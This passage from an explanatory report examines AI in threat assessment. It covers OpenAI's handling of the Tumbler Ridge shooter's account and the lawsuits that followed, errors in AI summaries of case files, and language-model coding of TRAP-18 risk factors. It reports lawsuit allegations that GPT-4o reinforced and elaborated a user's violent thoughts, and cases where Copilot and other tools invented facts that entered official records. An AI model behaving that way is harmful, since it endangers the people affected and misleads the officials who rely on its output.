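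O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described how the company had handled the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister sixteen days after the attack. O'Leary wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that O'Leary gives as its threshold for a referral.

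The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that staff disagreed about what to do, a fact the letter does not mention. About a dozen employees discussed the account, where Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. Some employees saw a possible warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it.

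After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning users failed to connect with the first. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. According to The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*, lawyers for the families allege that OpenAI tells people how to resume using ChatGPT after it closes their accounts for dangerous behaviour.

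OpenAI has since changed its criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the software's thresholds.

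Some of these changes came before the attack. O'Leary says OpenAI brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months" before her letter of late February. In the letter, she does not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the older criteria. Such a review would be a sensible precaution for any organisation that lowers its threshold, since people whom the new criteria would catch are most likely to be found among recently closed cases.

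### What the threshold did, and what hindsight cannot show

The old threshold required a threat to be both credible and imminent. In ordinary language, a threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and to be able to carry it out, and imminent if it is about to happen. The attack came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer in June 2025 could have found the threat credible and still concluded, correctly, that it was not imminent. The threshold may therefore have kept the police from hearing about a future killer while working exactly as OpenAI designed it.

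Threat assessment teams usually act before a threat is imminent. A team using the TRAP-18 may monitor a person for months because of one warning behaviour. OpenAI, by contrast, could only close her account or call the police, and closing the account removed its best source of information about what she was thinking.

OpenAI already knew what had happened when O'Leary said it would report the account today, so the statement does not show that the reviewers should have known. A fairer test would mix the account's June 2025 conversations with others that the software flagged that month, and see whether experienced assessors who do not know the outcome pick out the ones from this account.

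Whether OpenAI should have reported the attacker's account to police depends on how many other accounts looked similar. The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". If true, this is damaging to the company, but it also suggests that her messages may have done little to distinguish her from other users. If there were 2,000 similar accounts and one attacker, reporting them all would have been right once in 2,000 cases. If hers was among the worst five, the decision not to report it looks far harder to defend. OpenAI has published neither the messages nor the number of comparable accounts.

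No one knows what the police would have done with a report. British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that a single telephone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) "could have prevented the tragedy", according to *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026). Officers might have found and removed weapons, or persuaded her family to get help. They might also have spoken briefly with a teenager who denied everything, and closed the case. A report in June would have given them eight months to learn more, which is a good reason to make one, but it would not have guaranteed that they prevented the attack.

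Other companies also had relevant information. Van Rootselaar allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox, and took part in online discussions of gun videos. An investigator with all of this information would have had more evidence than OpenAI's reviewers did.

### The lawsuits

The mother of a badly wounded 12-year-old brought the first case in British Columbia in March 2026. According to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*, she alleges that OpenAI knew of the shooter's long-range planning and did nothing. Seven families sued in San Francisco in April, and people who were at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, filed 30 more complaints in September. The claims remain allegations, and no court had tested them when Global News reported the April suits.

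Most of the dispute is about what happened between the reviewers and their managers. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the RCMP. The September complaints also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI denies this. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision, and says that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no role.

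The two accounts imply different remedies. If managers overruled a clear recommendation from trained investigators, the screening worked and the company needs to change who makes the final decision. If the investigators applied the criteria as written and the case did not meet them, the criteria were at fault, and changing the decision-maker would have made no difference. The reviewers may also have disagreed among themselves, as the Wall Street Journal's reporting suggests, in which case each side can find employees who support its version.

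The families also blame ChatGPT's replies. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that GPT-4o, the model the shooter used, reinforced and elaborated on users' violent thoughts instead of challenging them. If the complaint is right, the model's replies failed as a safeguard before screening did.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 21 September. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province wants OpenAI to pay its recovery costs, including the cost of a new school. It also wants a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. Altman had apologised to the community in April for not alerting the police.

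OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes its argument that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. The plaintiffs also have a financial reason to prefer an American court, since British Columbia's law sharply limits what families can recover when a child dies.

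In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. It argued mainly that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games (McIntyre 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, had compared OpenAI to a psychotherapist, because California requires therapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Its lawyers are also trying to block the release of thousands of messages between the shooter and ChatGPT, which are the best evidence of what the reviewers could have known.

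Even if a court finds that such a duty exists, the plaintiffs may struggle to show that breaking it caused the deaths. Lee points out in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that no Canadian court has decided either question for a technology company.

### What 200 referrals leave out

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. It did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned a specific victim, or how many led to an arrest. Rijo notes that it also left out the number of users and conversations it had screened and the figures for earlier quarters. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the company reports more people than it did before Tumbler Ridge.

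At the rates in the invented example, a service with 500 million users would refer about 8,600 people, of whom 3,600 would be dangerous. OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, made a little over 200 referrals in three months. That count alone is not enough to tell whether violent intent is much rarer than one user in 100,000, OpenAI's reviewers are much better at clearing harmless people than those in the example, or the company is missing most of the dangerous users.

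A useful report would include how many accounts were flagged by the software, how many were read by reviewers, how many went to investigators, how many reached the police, and what the police concluded. Those conclusions would show how often officers considered a referral worth acting on, though not how many attacks the referrals prevented.

OpenAI already publishes detailed counts in other areas. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. OpenAI makes these child-safety reports at about 300 times the rate of the violence referrals. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, and software can recognise known images by their digital fingerprints. Violent sentences have no such fingerprints and are often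 legal to write, so a similar duty to report threats would require many more difficult judgments.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) gives early 2027 as the date of the first one. OpenAI has promised to include relevant data and anonymised examples, but has not committed to publishing the number of bans or referral counts by country.

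### What the police receive

OpenAI supported its claim about disrupted plots with two news reports. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

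The lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's own messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they could not see what he was responding to. A user who types "yes, tonight" might be accepting a suggestion about a violent act, dinner or the next chapter of a story. The replies would also show whether ChatGPT tried to calm him down or encouraged him, and whether he was the first to mention his son.

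A company has an interest in leaving out its chatbot's replies, since they might show that its product behaved badly. This does not mean that OpenAI withheld the replies for this reason, or even that the lawyer is right. A police force that receives a report should ask for the full exchange, with times, before it treats a message as a plan. It should also ask for any earlier conversations that the company's reviewers relied on.

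Anthropic reported a Florida woman who had allegedly told Claude of a plan to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. The company judged the threat credible. Wilkins does not say whether the police received Claude's replies. One case also cannot show how often Anthropic reports its users or how often those reports are justified.

According to the sheriff, the woman said she had used Claude like a diary, which complicates the judgment. Leakage in the TRAP-18 requires telling a third party, and a person writing in what she thinks is a private diary may not be telling anyone. She might be more candid there than with a friend, or she might be writing down anger she doesn't intend to act on. The research on leakage comes largely from letters, conversations and public posts, so assessors should be careful about applying it to chatbot messages.

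### School software and police tip lines

Schools have used similar software for longer. In Lawrence, Kansas, the monitoring company Gaggle sent schools more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, according to records the Associated Press obtained in 2025. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework.

That is a better record than one would expect given how rare planned attacks are, mainly because the software also looks for signs of self-harm, bullying, drug use and other problems that are much more common among pupils. The share of violence alerts that are correct could be far lower. The records also don't show how many pupils in difficulty the software missed.

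A school's response to an alert matters as much as how often alerts are right. A counsellor who talks to three pupils to find one who needs help has probably spent the time well. But the Associated Press reported that police arrested a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee and held her overnight after software flagged an offensive joke in a chat with her classmates. The software's maker said the school had not used it as intended. Some monitoring companies contact the police themselves, so school staff have no chance to recognise a joke first.

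The share of serious cases should be higher on a police tip line than in ordinary chatbot conversations, because somebody has already become worried enough to report a person. The difficulty is reading the urgent tips in time. People working without a software ranking can also miss a clear warning. In January 2018, someone close to Nikolas Cruz warned the FBI's tip line that he owned guns and might attack a school. Staff did not pass the warning to the local field office, and five weeks later he killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida.

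The FBI uses an algorithm to score tips and put those with the highest scores first in the queue for human review, according to the US Justice Department's 2023 inventory of AI uses. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory lists a product from the software company Palantir that uses language models to translate and summarize tips sent to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE's tips concern immigration and other crimes as well as violence, but the same methods would suit any tip line.

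Ranking tips is safer than filtering them if staff eventually read every tip, because a low score then delays a tip instead of discarding it. During a busy week, though, low-ranked tips may wait for days, and for an urgent threat that can be as bad as discarding the tip. Agencies could check for this by picking some tips at random each day and having staff read them immediately, without seeing the scores. If staff find urgent tips with low scores, the agency learns that the ranking is failing without waiting for an attack.

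### Should companies report more people?

The strongest reason for a lower threshold is that a company sees only part of a person's life. Its reviewers may have a few days of violent messages, while the police have a record of earlier visits and a school knows about a recent expulsion. Each of these facts may not be alarming by itself, and if the company waits until its own evidence is conclusive, nobody can put them together. Early reports also leave time for milder responses, such as treatment or a talk with the family, which are no longer possible once an attack is imminent.

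Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that "the only people looking at safety systems" also make money from them. He favours laws that require companies to report violent threats. Under a clear legal duty to report, a company could not let the embarrassment of a report influence its decision, whether or not that happened in the Tumbler Ridge case.

A lower threshold would also wrongly expose more people. In the example above, a looser screen brought in about 110 more harmless people for each additional dangerous one. Many communities would accept 110 polite visits from a trained officer for a good chance of stopping a school shooting, but far fewer would accept 110 arrests. If the authorities held each of those people for 54 days, as they did the Brazilian farmer, they would spend more than 16 years in custody in total. Some of the dangerous people would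 never have acted on their intent, so the number of people wrongly reported for each attack prevented would be even higher.

Lowering the threshold for passing reports to police can make a true warning less likely to receive proper attention. A force that receives a hundred weak reports a month has less time for a strong one, and its officers may learn to expect nothing useful from such reports.

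Privacy matters for safety as well as for its own sake. Some people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts because the thoughts frighten them and they have nobody else to tell. NPR quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who worries that strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them. If users expect any dark remark to reach the police, some will stop making them and others will switch to a model on their own computer, where no company can read what they write. A determined attacker has more reason to switch than someone in distress. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but it means a threshold tested on today's conversations may work less well once users know about it.

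The argument for reporting earlier is much stronger when the report goes to a specialist team that can check other records and send a mental health worker than when it leads straight to an arrest. A company could set a lower threshold for reports to such a team than for emergency calls. OpenAI has added some steps between banning a user and calling the police. Since July 2026, for example, it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, though this helps only if the parents can safely step in.

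Canadian politicians want the law to set the threshold but have not yet settled how. The B.C. government (2026) has asked Ottawa for national standards, including clear thresholds for when AI companies must report a credible risk. Lee argues that the province could pass its own reporting law in a single legislative session, much faster than it could win a lawsuit, and cites a former B.C. attorney general who also favours such a law. The federal government has proposed a digital safety bill that touches on chatbots. In late September the prime minister, Mark Carney, said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, could not establish whether he meant that bill or a separate one. If Parliament requires reports only for imminent threats, a company that finds an account like Van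 Rootselaar's eight months before an attack may still have no duty to report it.

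## Summarising a person's file

The file an assessor receives on one person may hold interview transcripts, police logs, emails, school reports and an earlier assessor's notes, many of which repeat one another. A summary affects which facts the assessor sees first and, on a busy day, which ones the assessor sees at all.

### How a model turns a file into a summary

The user gives the model the documents and an instruction, such as "summarise the concerns about this person in 300 words". The model writes the summary by estimating what text is likely to come next. The documents strongly influence those estimates, so most sentences in a typical summary are correct. But the model does not copy facts across from the file, and it doesn't check its sentences against the file unless someone has set it up to do so. EIN quotes a similar point from a legal opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools,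 which "create new text" for officials to consider rather than index existing text.

Errors can also enter before the model starts writing. If the source is a recorded conversation, speech recognition software first transcribes it, and a missed "not" will carry through to the summary. If the file is too long for the model to read at once, the system may summarise it in parts and then combine the results. The model may then never read a statement in the first part alongside its correction in the ninth. Other systems search the file for passages that seem relevant and give the model only those.

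### Four errors in one invented file

Take an invented warehouse worker, Hale, who lost his job in February. His file contains four documents:

- A manager's note of 3 March: "Priya says Tom heard Hale say 'they'll be sorry'."
- The manager's email to the personnel department on 4 March: "Hale has threatened staff."
- A police log of 6 March: "Personnel department reports threats to staff."
- An interview with Hale on 12 March: "I might have said they'd be sorry when the orders backed up. I had a shotgun for clay shooting, but I sold it in January."

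A model could get this short file wrong in four ways.

| Error | In the file | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | Nothing about the manager's home | "Hale has driven past his manager's house." |
| Omission | Hale had a shotgun but says he sold it in January | "Hale has owned a shotgun." |
| Changed tone or certainty | "I might have said they'd be sorry when the orders backed up." | "Hale admits threatening colleagues." |
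| Lost provenance | One remark, which Tom heard and three documents pass on | "Three separate sources report threats." |

The invented drive past the house could change how a team handles the case. An assessor using the TRAP-18 might read it as preparation for an attack and mark the pathway item as present, which would be enough to put the case under active management. This invention is also the easiest of these errors to catch, because anyone who checks the file will see that it doesn't mention the drive.

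Checking each sentence of the summary against the file would not reveal that the summary omits the sale, because "Hale has owned a shotgun" is true and the file supports it. Only someone who reads the interview will learn that Hale says he no longer has the gun.

Changes of tone can make a person look more dangerous, as when Hale's "might have" became an admission, or less dangerous, as in a case from Australia. *AI is being used in social services* (Maitra, Sleep and colleagues, 2025) describes a child protection worker in the state of Victoria who used ChatGPT to draft documents. ChatGPT referred to a doll used for sexual purposes as an "age-appropriate toy". The text still mentioned the doll, but a reader would have taken it as a sign that the child was well cared for. The state's information commissioner then banned generative AI in child protection.

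Lost provenance makes weak evidence look strong. Suppose the assessor starts with a 20% chance that Hale threatened anyone, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that a report of a threat is four times as likely if he made one as if he did not. One report multiplies the odds by 4, giving 1 to 1, or 50%. Three independent reports would multiply them by 64, giving 16 to 1, or 94%. But the email and the police log add nothing to what Tom heard, so the assessor should stay at 50%.

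The error began when the manager turned third-hand hearsay into "Hale has threatened staff", before any software read the file. A model that summarised the email faithfully would repeat the mistake. It could trace the claim to its origin only if it also had the note of 3 March and connected the two.

### The football match that never took place

In 2025 a false statement from an AI search ended up in a British police assessment, and several official inquiries have since examined how. The assessment concerned a group of football supporters, whereas threat assessors usually assess individuals, but staff did many of the same things. They gathered material from several sources, condensed it into a briefing and gave it to the people making the decision.

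Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. A safety advisory group convened by the city council considered the risks, relying mainly on West Midlands Police. The force had good reason to worry, because in September it received intelligence that some people in local communities were calling on others to "arm themselves". At first, it still planned for the away supporters to attend. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, the "tipping point" was the force's view of the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

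On 16 October the advisory group recommended that no Maccabi supporters receive tickets. After strong public criticism, its chair asked the police for a written report so that the group could reconsider on 24 October. That report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs had played no such match.

The home secretary had asked the police inspectorate to examine the affair. Its head, Sir Andy Cooke (2026), gave his preliminary views in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter dated 14 January. An interviewee from the force told his inspectors "in clear terms" that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

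The false match cannot have caused the original recommendation, because the group made it eight days before receiving the report. Cooke found that the force's spoken briefing on 16 October did not contain the errors in its written documents. But the Home Affairs Committee found that a letter the force sent on 10 October, before the recommendation, already included questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. The ban remained in place after the group met on 24 October.

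The match was also the least damaging of the eight errors that Cooke listed in the written report. Five of the others show how far it had moved from the evidence about Amsterdam:

| Claim in the force's report | Evidence that Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and recalled giving 5,000 as the figure for a match in Paris |
| Maccabi supporters tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down; official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
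| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Single incidents were reported as several, a figure for one city was attributed to another, and a victim's side was described as the attackers. A language model or a tired officer could make all of these errors. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam came from Copilot, but it did not set out the source of each claim. Craig Guildford, then chief constable, said the figure of 5,000 officers was instead a "professional assumption".

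Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's recommendation. The inspectorate defined this as a tendency to interpret new information as confirming what one already believes (Jacques, 2026, *'Confirmation bias' influenced WMP's recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). Seven of the eight errors made the disorder look worse or the supporters more dangerous, as one would expect if staff accepted alarming claims more readily than reassuring ones. The force spoke to the Dutch police but apparently not to police in places where Maccabi had played more recently. It consulted Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part.

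Not using Copilot would therefore have prevented the false match and perhaps some of the exaggeration, but it would not have changed the habit of mind that let both into the report. The ordinary safeguards also failed. Some of the material bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Checking a list of West Ham's fixtures would have quickly revealed the mistake.

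The force then could not explain where the sentence had come from. Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee on 1 December that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used AI. On 6 January he said the force did not use AI and the source was a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct this, saying the sentence came from Copilot. The committee accepted that he had not misled it deliberately, because nobody had told him about Copilot, although others in the force knew by 6 January. It criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" and noted evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. The Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026) reports that Guildford stepped down in January.

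In covering the case, Jacques wrote that Cooke had found that the chief constable himself had used AI to compile the false intelligence, but Cooke had written only that the force carried out the search.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) is investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. In an update on 26 August, the IOPC (2026) said there was an indication that Guildford, a senior officer and the staff member may have committed gross misconduct. It alleges that the staff member took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The senior officer allegedly failed to make sure the report was accurate, and Guildford may have failed to ensure it was properly scrutinised. The IOPC has not decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

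People discovered this error because football results are public. If a summary of a confidential file contains a false statement that the person drove past someone's house, there may be no public record to contradict it, and the person may never see the summary.

### Asylum interviews

Specialists checked every summary in the Home Office's 2024 trial of its asylum tool, so the trial is more useful for estimating how often summaries contain errors, which one case cannot show. The trial also concerned files about individuals, with interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more.

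The Home Office ran the trial in two offices, chosen because they were available, over two periods of eight weeks. Sixty officials used the tool in the first period and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without it in each period. They logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. By the officials' own records, the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, or 32% of the time spent reviewing transcripts, which implies that reviewing one took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

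The specialists removed 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete before any official saw them, so the reported benefits come from the other 91%. Reviewers later checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool, but that result cannot show what happens when an official receives a flawed summary. The published evaluation does not report how much time the specialists spent, so the net saving is unknown.

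In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the Home Office would keep flawed summaries away from caseworkers as the tool went into regular use. In his reply, published by Parallel Parliament, the minister mentioned regular checks on interviews and decisions, and feedback arrangements that the Home Office was still setting out. He did not mention anyone checking each summary before caseworkers receive it. If nobody does, and the tool still makes errors at the rate seen in the trial, about 90 of every 1,000 summaries they receive will be flawed. The rate may have changed since 2024, but the Home Office would need to repeat the specialists' check to find out.

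Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that nobody outside the ministry knows how the errors were distributed across nationalities, languages, or simple and complex cases. An average error rate of 9% could mean 5% in 800 simple cases and 25% in 200 complex ones. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but acknowledged the trial was too small to test every characteristic. This would be a serious gap for threat assessors, because cases with long, contradictory files are often the ones that worry them most.

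The officials mostly liked the tool. Of the 26 who answered a survey after the first period, 77% said summaries helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using it. Only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in that information. None of the 11 officials interviewed later thought a summary had influenced their decision. People are poor judges of this, because someone who reads a one-sided summary first may not notice that it shaped how they read the transcript.

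### Transcription tools in social work

Social workers use tools that record a conversation and write the official note of it. Although councils call them transcription tools, they also summarise, because the note contains only part of what people said.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, studied these tools in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises people who need social care. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, described the results in a webinar; the transcript is CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. The study involved 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools.

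Most said they saved time, though the amount ranged from two or three minutes here and there to half the time spent producing documents. Some were able to finish work at a normal hour for the first time in years. They also listened better, because they no longer had to take notes during a visit. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that his pilot team saved up to nine hours a week on average. He requires staff to edit every note and managers to check the records. His council has trained 1,100 people to use its tool, Magic Notes, but only about 300 use it regularly.

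The interviews also revealed serious errors. One tool wrote that a person had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, which nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker noticed the error and deleted it. In a threat assessment, a sentence like that could lead a team to think that the person saw no future and had little to lose. Other records contained the wrong names, or gave space to the weather and someone's pets when the important matter was a child's distress over their parents' arguments. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific".

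The interviewees all agreed that the social worker has to check the record, but they disagreed about what checking means. According to CELCIS, some read line by line and saved no time, while others spent two minutes looking for obvious mistakes before pasting the note into the council's system. None thought that errors were getting through in their own work, but several were worried about their colleagues' records. Because these accounts conflict, an agency can't rely on its staff to know how many errors survive and has to compare finished notes with the recordings.

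Few councils seem to do this. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". Evaluations mostly measure time saved, because that is usually why a council bought the tool. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that research funded by Beam, which makes Magic Notes, also found time savings and better contact with clients, along with inaccuracies and assumptions that took time to correct. Interviews can reveal what kinds of error occur, but neither study gives a rate to compare with the Home Office's 9%.

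People who rely on social care also want someone to check the AI's summaries. In an experiment that the law lecturer Jed Meers presented at the CELCIS webinar, English carers each read one of several descriptions of a care assessment. Those who read that a social worker had checked the AI's summary rated the process as more transparent, but worse for privacy, than those who read about handwritten notes. Ratings were much lower on almost every question when the description did not mention a check.

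### The same record about a man and a woman

Summaries can give different impressions of two people with the same record, even when every sentence is accurate. Rickman (2025) found a way to measure this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*.

The study began with real descriptions, written by social workers, of the care needs of 617 older people in London. A language model swapped the gender in each one, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", and changed nothing else. Software compared the two versions and discarded pairs whose sentences did not match in length. Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Since the records in each pair contained the same facts, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

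Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women, but Google's Gemma, released in the same year, showed many. It used words for mental health 3,623 times in summaries about men and 3,351 times in those about women. "Complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and 18 of the 19 uses of "disabled" were about men. In one pair of summaries, the man had gone into hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Two older models, BART and T5, also showed some differences.

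The main cause was that Gemma left out women's conditions or described them vaguely, not that it invented details. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original record and found 18 cases, or about one in every 1,600 summaries. The search would not have found invented events, threats or family quarrels, so other kinds of invention may be more common.

A person whose problems stand out may get help sooner in social care, but in a threat assessment the same emphasis could make a man seem more disturbed than a woman with an identical history. The pattern may not carry over, especially as Rickman removed records that mentioned domestic violence, because swapping the gender would have changed the situation they described. The records were also no more than 500 words long, and both Llama 3 and Gemma date from 2024. The study did not test whether care workers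 would have made different decisions after reading the summaries.

An agency can easily reuse the method, however, by changing the person's gender, nationality or religion in old case files and seeing which facts disappear from the summaries. Reading one summary at a time would not reveal such a pattern, because each of Gemma's sentences about a woman could be true. The agency should test the exact model it plans to use, because two models of the same age gave opposite results here.

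### What a checkable summary contains

A summary is easier to check if it shows where each claim came from. Software can number every passage in the file before the model reads it, and instruct the model to attach the number of the supporting passage to each claim. The reader can then click on a number to see the original passage. The Home Office left such references out of its trial to keep the tool simple, and some officials said this was why they saved little time. The ministry's other tool, which searches for information about countries, supplied references. Users were satisfied with the information and references for 82% of their queries.

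Links should lead back to the person who saw or heard the event, not just to the latest document that mentions it. For Hale, part of the summary might look like this:

| Claim | Source in the file | Who knows first-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hale may have said "they'll be sorry" | Manager's note, 3 March; repeated in the email of 4 March and the police log of 6 March | Tom |
| Hale says he was talking about late orders | Interview, 12 March: "I might have said they'd be sorry when the orders backed up" | Hale |
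| Hale says he no longer has his shotgun | Interview, 12 March: "I sold it in January" | Hale |

The three documents about the remark now share one row, so nobody will count them as three witnesses. The quotations keep Hale's "might have" and the words about the orders, which could decide whether an assessor reads the remark as a threat. Threats, denials, stated plans and remarks about weapons should always appear in the person's own words, with enough of the surrounding sentence to show what they meant.

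A simple program can confirm that each quotation appears word for word in the passage it cites, which catches invented quotations without taking up anyone's time. It cannot determine whether the passage supports the claim. A model could link "Hale admits threatening colleagues" to a passage in the interview that contains no such admission, and the program would not detect the error. Someone still has to read the passage, but reading three lines is much faster than searching 50 pages for them.

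Links don't help the assessor find facts that the summary leaves out. The software could also list the passages that no claim cites, so that the assessor can skim them. If no claim cited Hale's interview, the whole interview would be on that list. But if the summary cited his sentence about the shotgun and left out the sale, the list wouldn't reveal the omission, because the software would count that sentence as used. In a long file the list may be long too, and an assessor about to make a serious decision should still read the most important documents in full.

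The summary should also list gaps. In Hale's case, nobody has interviewed Tom, seen a record of the shotgun's sale or asked whether Hale has other weapons. "No record of violence" can mean that someone searched and found nothing, or that nobody searched, and the summary should make clear which. The difference matters even more if a model will later rate the risk, since it may treat a missing fact as reassuring or alarming.

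Evidence against the concern should have its own heading, because a model asked to "summarise the concerns" may leave out whatever weakens them. For Hale, this section would contain his explanation of the remark and his statement that he sold the gun. West Midlands Police had official Dutch reports showing that the person in the canal was a Maccabi supporter. If the force had been required to complete such a section, somebody would have had a reason to look for that fact and show it to the advisory group. If a search finds no evidence against the concern, the model should write that none was found, so that it doesn't fill the section with invented reassurance.

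All of this depends on the agency keeping the originals, whatever rules it adopts for drafts. An officer from West Midlands Police took handwritten notes of the call with Dutch commanders on 1 October, turned them into an email and then threw the notes away. Nobody had recorded the call and the participants' accounts differ, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said.

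## Coding risk factors and proposing a rating

When a model only summarizes a case, the assessor decides what the facts mean. When it codes the case, the model makes part of that decision, because marking a risk factor "present" or "absent" means applying a definition to the facts. To propose an overall rating, it must also weigh the facts. Researchers have tested both coding and rating, mostly on invented cases or very few cases, and mostly by comparing the model's output with experts' judgments.

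### Eighteen marks on one man

Acklin and colleagues tested coding on a real case, which they anonymised and described in 2,850 words. In a preliminary test, ChatGPT-4o could describe the TRAP-18 but got its items wrong, so they gave it a 2,430-word guide to the definitions. They asked it to mark each item and give its evidence and reasons. They told it to mark an item absent if the evidence was unclear, which can make missing information look reassuring.

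Two trained people who also co-wrote the paper coded the same text. Marvin Acklin is a senior forensic psychologist, and his marks served as the standard. Julia Kupper is a linguist who has used the instrument in casework and research. The coding took each of them hours, while the model finished in less than two minutes.

All three marked fixation, leakage and a directly communicated threat as present, and the other five warning behaviours as absent. They disagreed on five of the ten background characteristics, which the table shows.

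| Background characteristic | Acklin | Kupper | Model | Model after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt to join a group | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Dependence on an online community | Absent | Present | Absent | Unknown |
| Increasingly strident thinking and emotion | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |
| Failure to form lasting sexual relationships | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
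| History of criminal violence | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |

The last column shows the results after Acklin and colleagues tried to correct the model. They suspected that the phrase "failure to affiliate" in the guide had led to a wrong mark on one item, so they changed it to "rejection by". The model's mark on that item then matched both people's. But its marks on two other items also changed, although their definitions had not, and its agreement with Acklin fell from eight items to seven.

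### How kappa allows for chance

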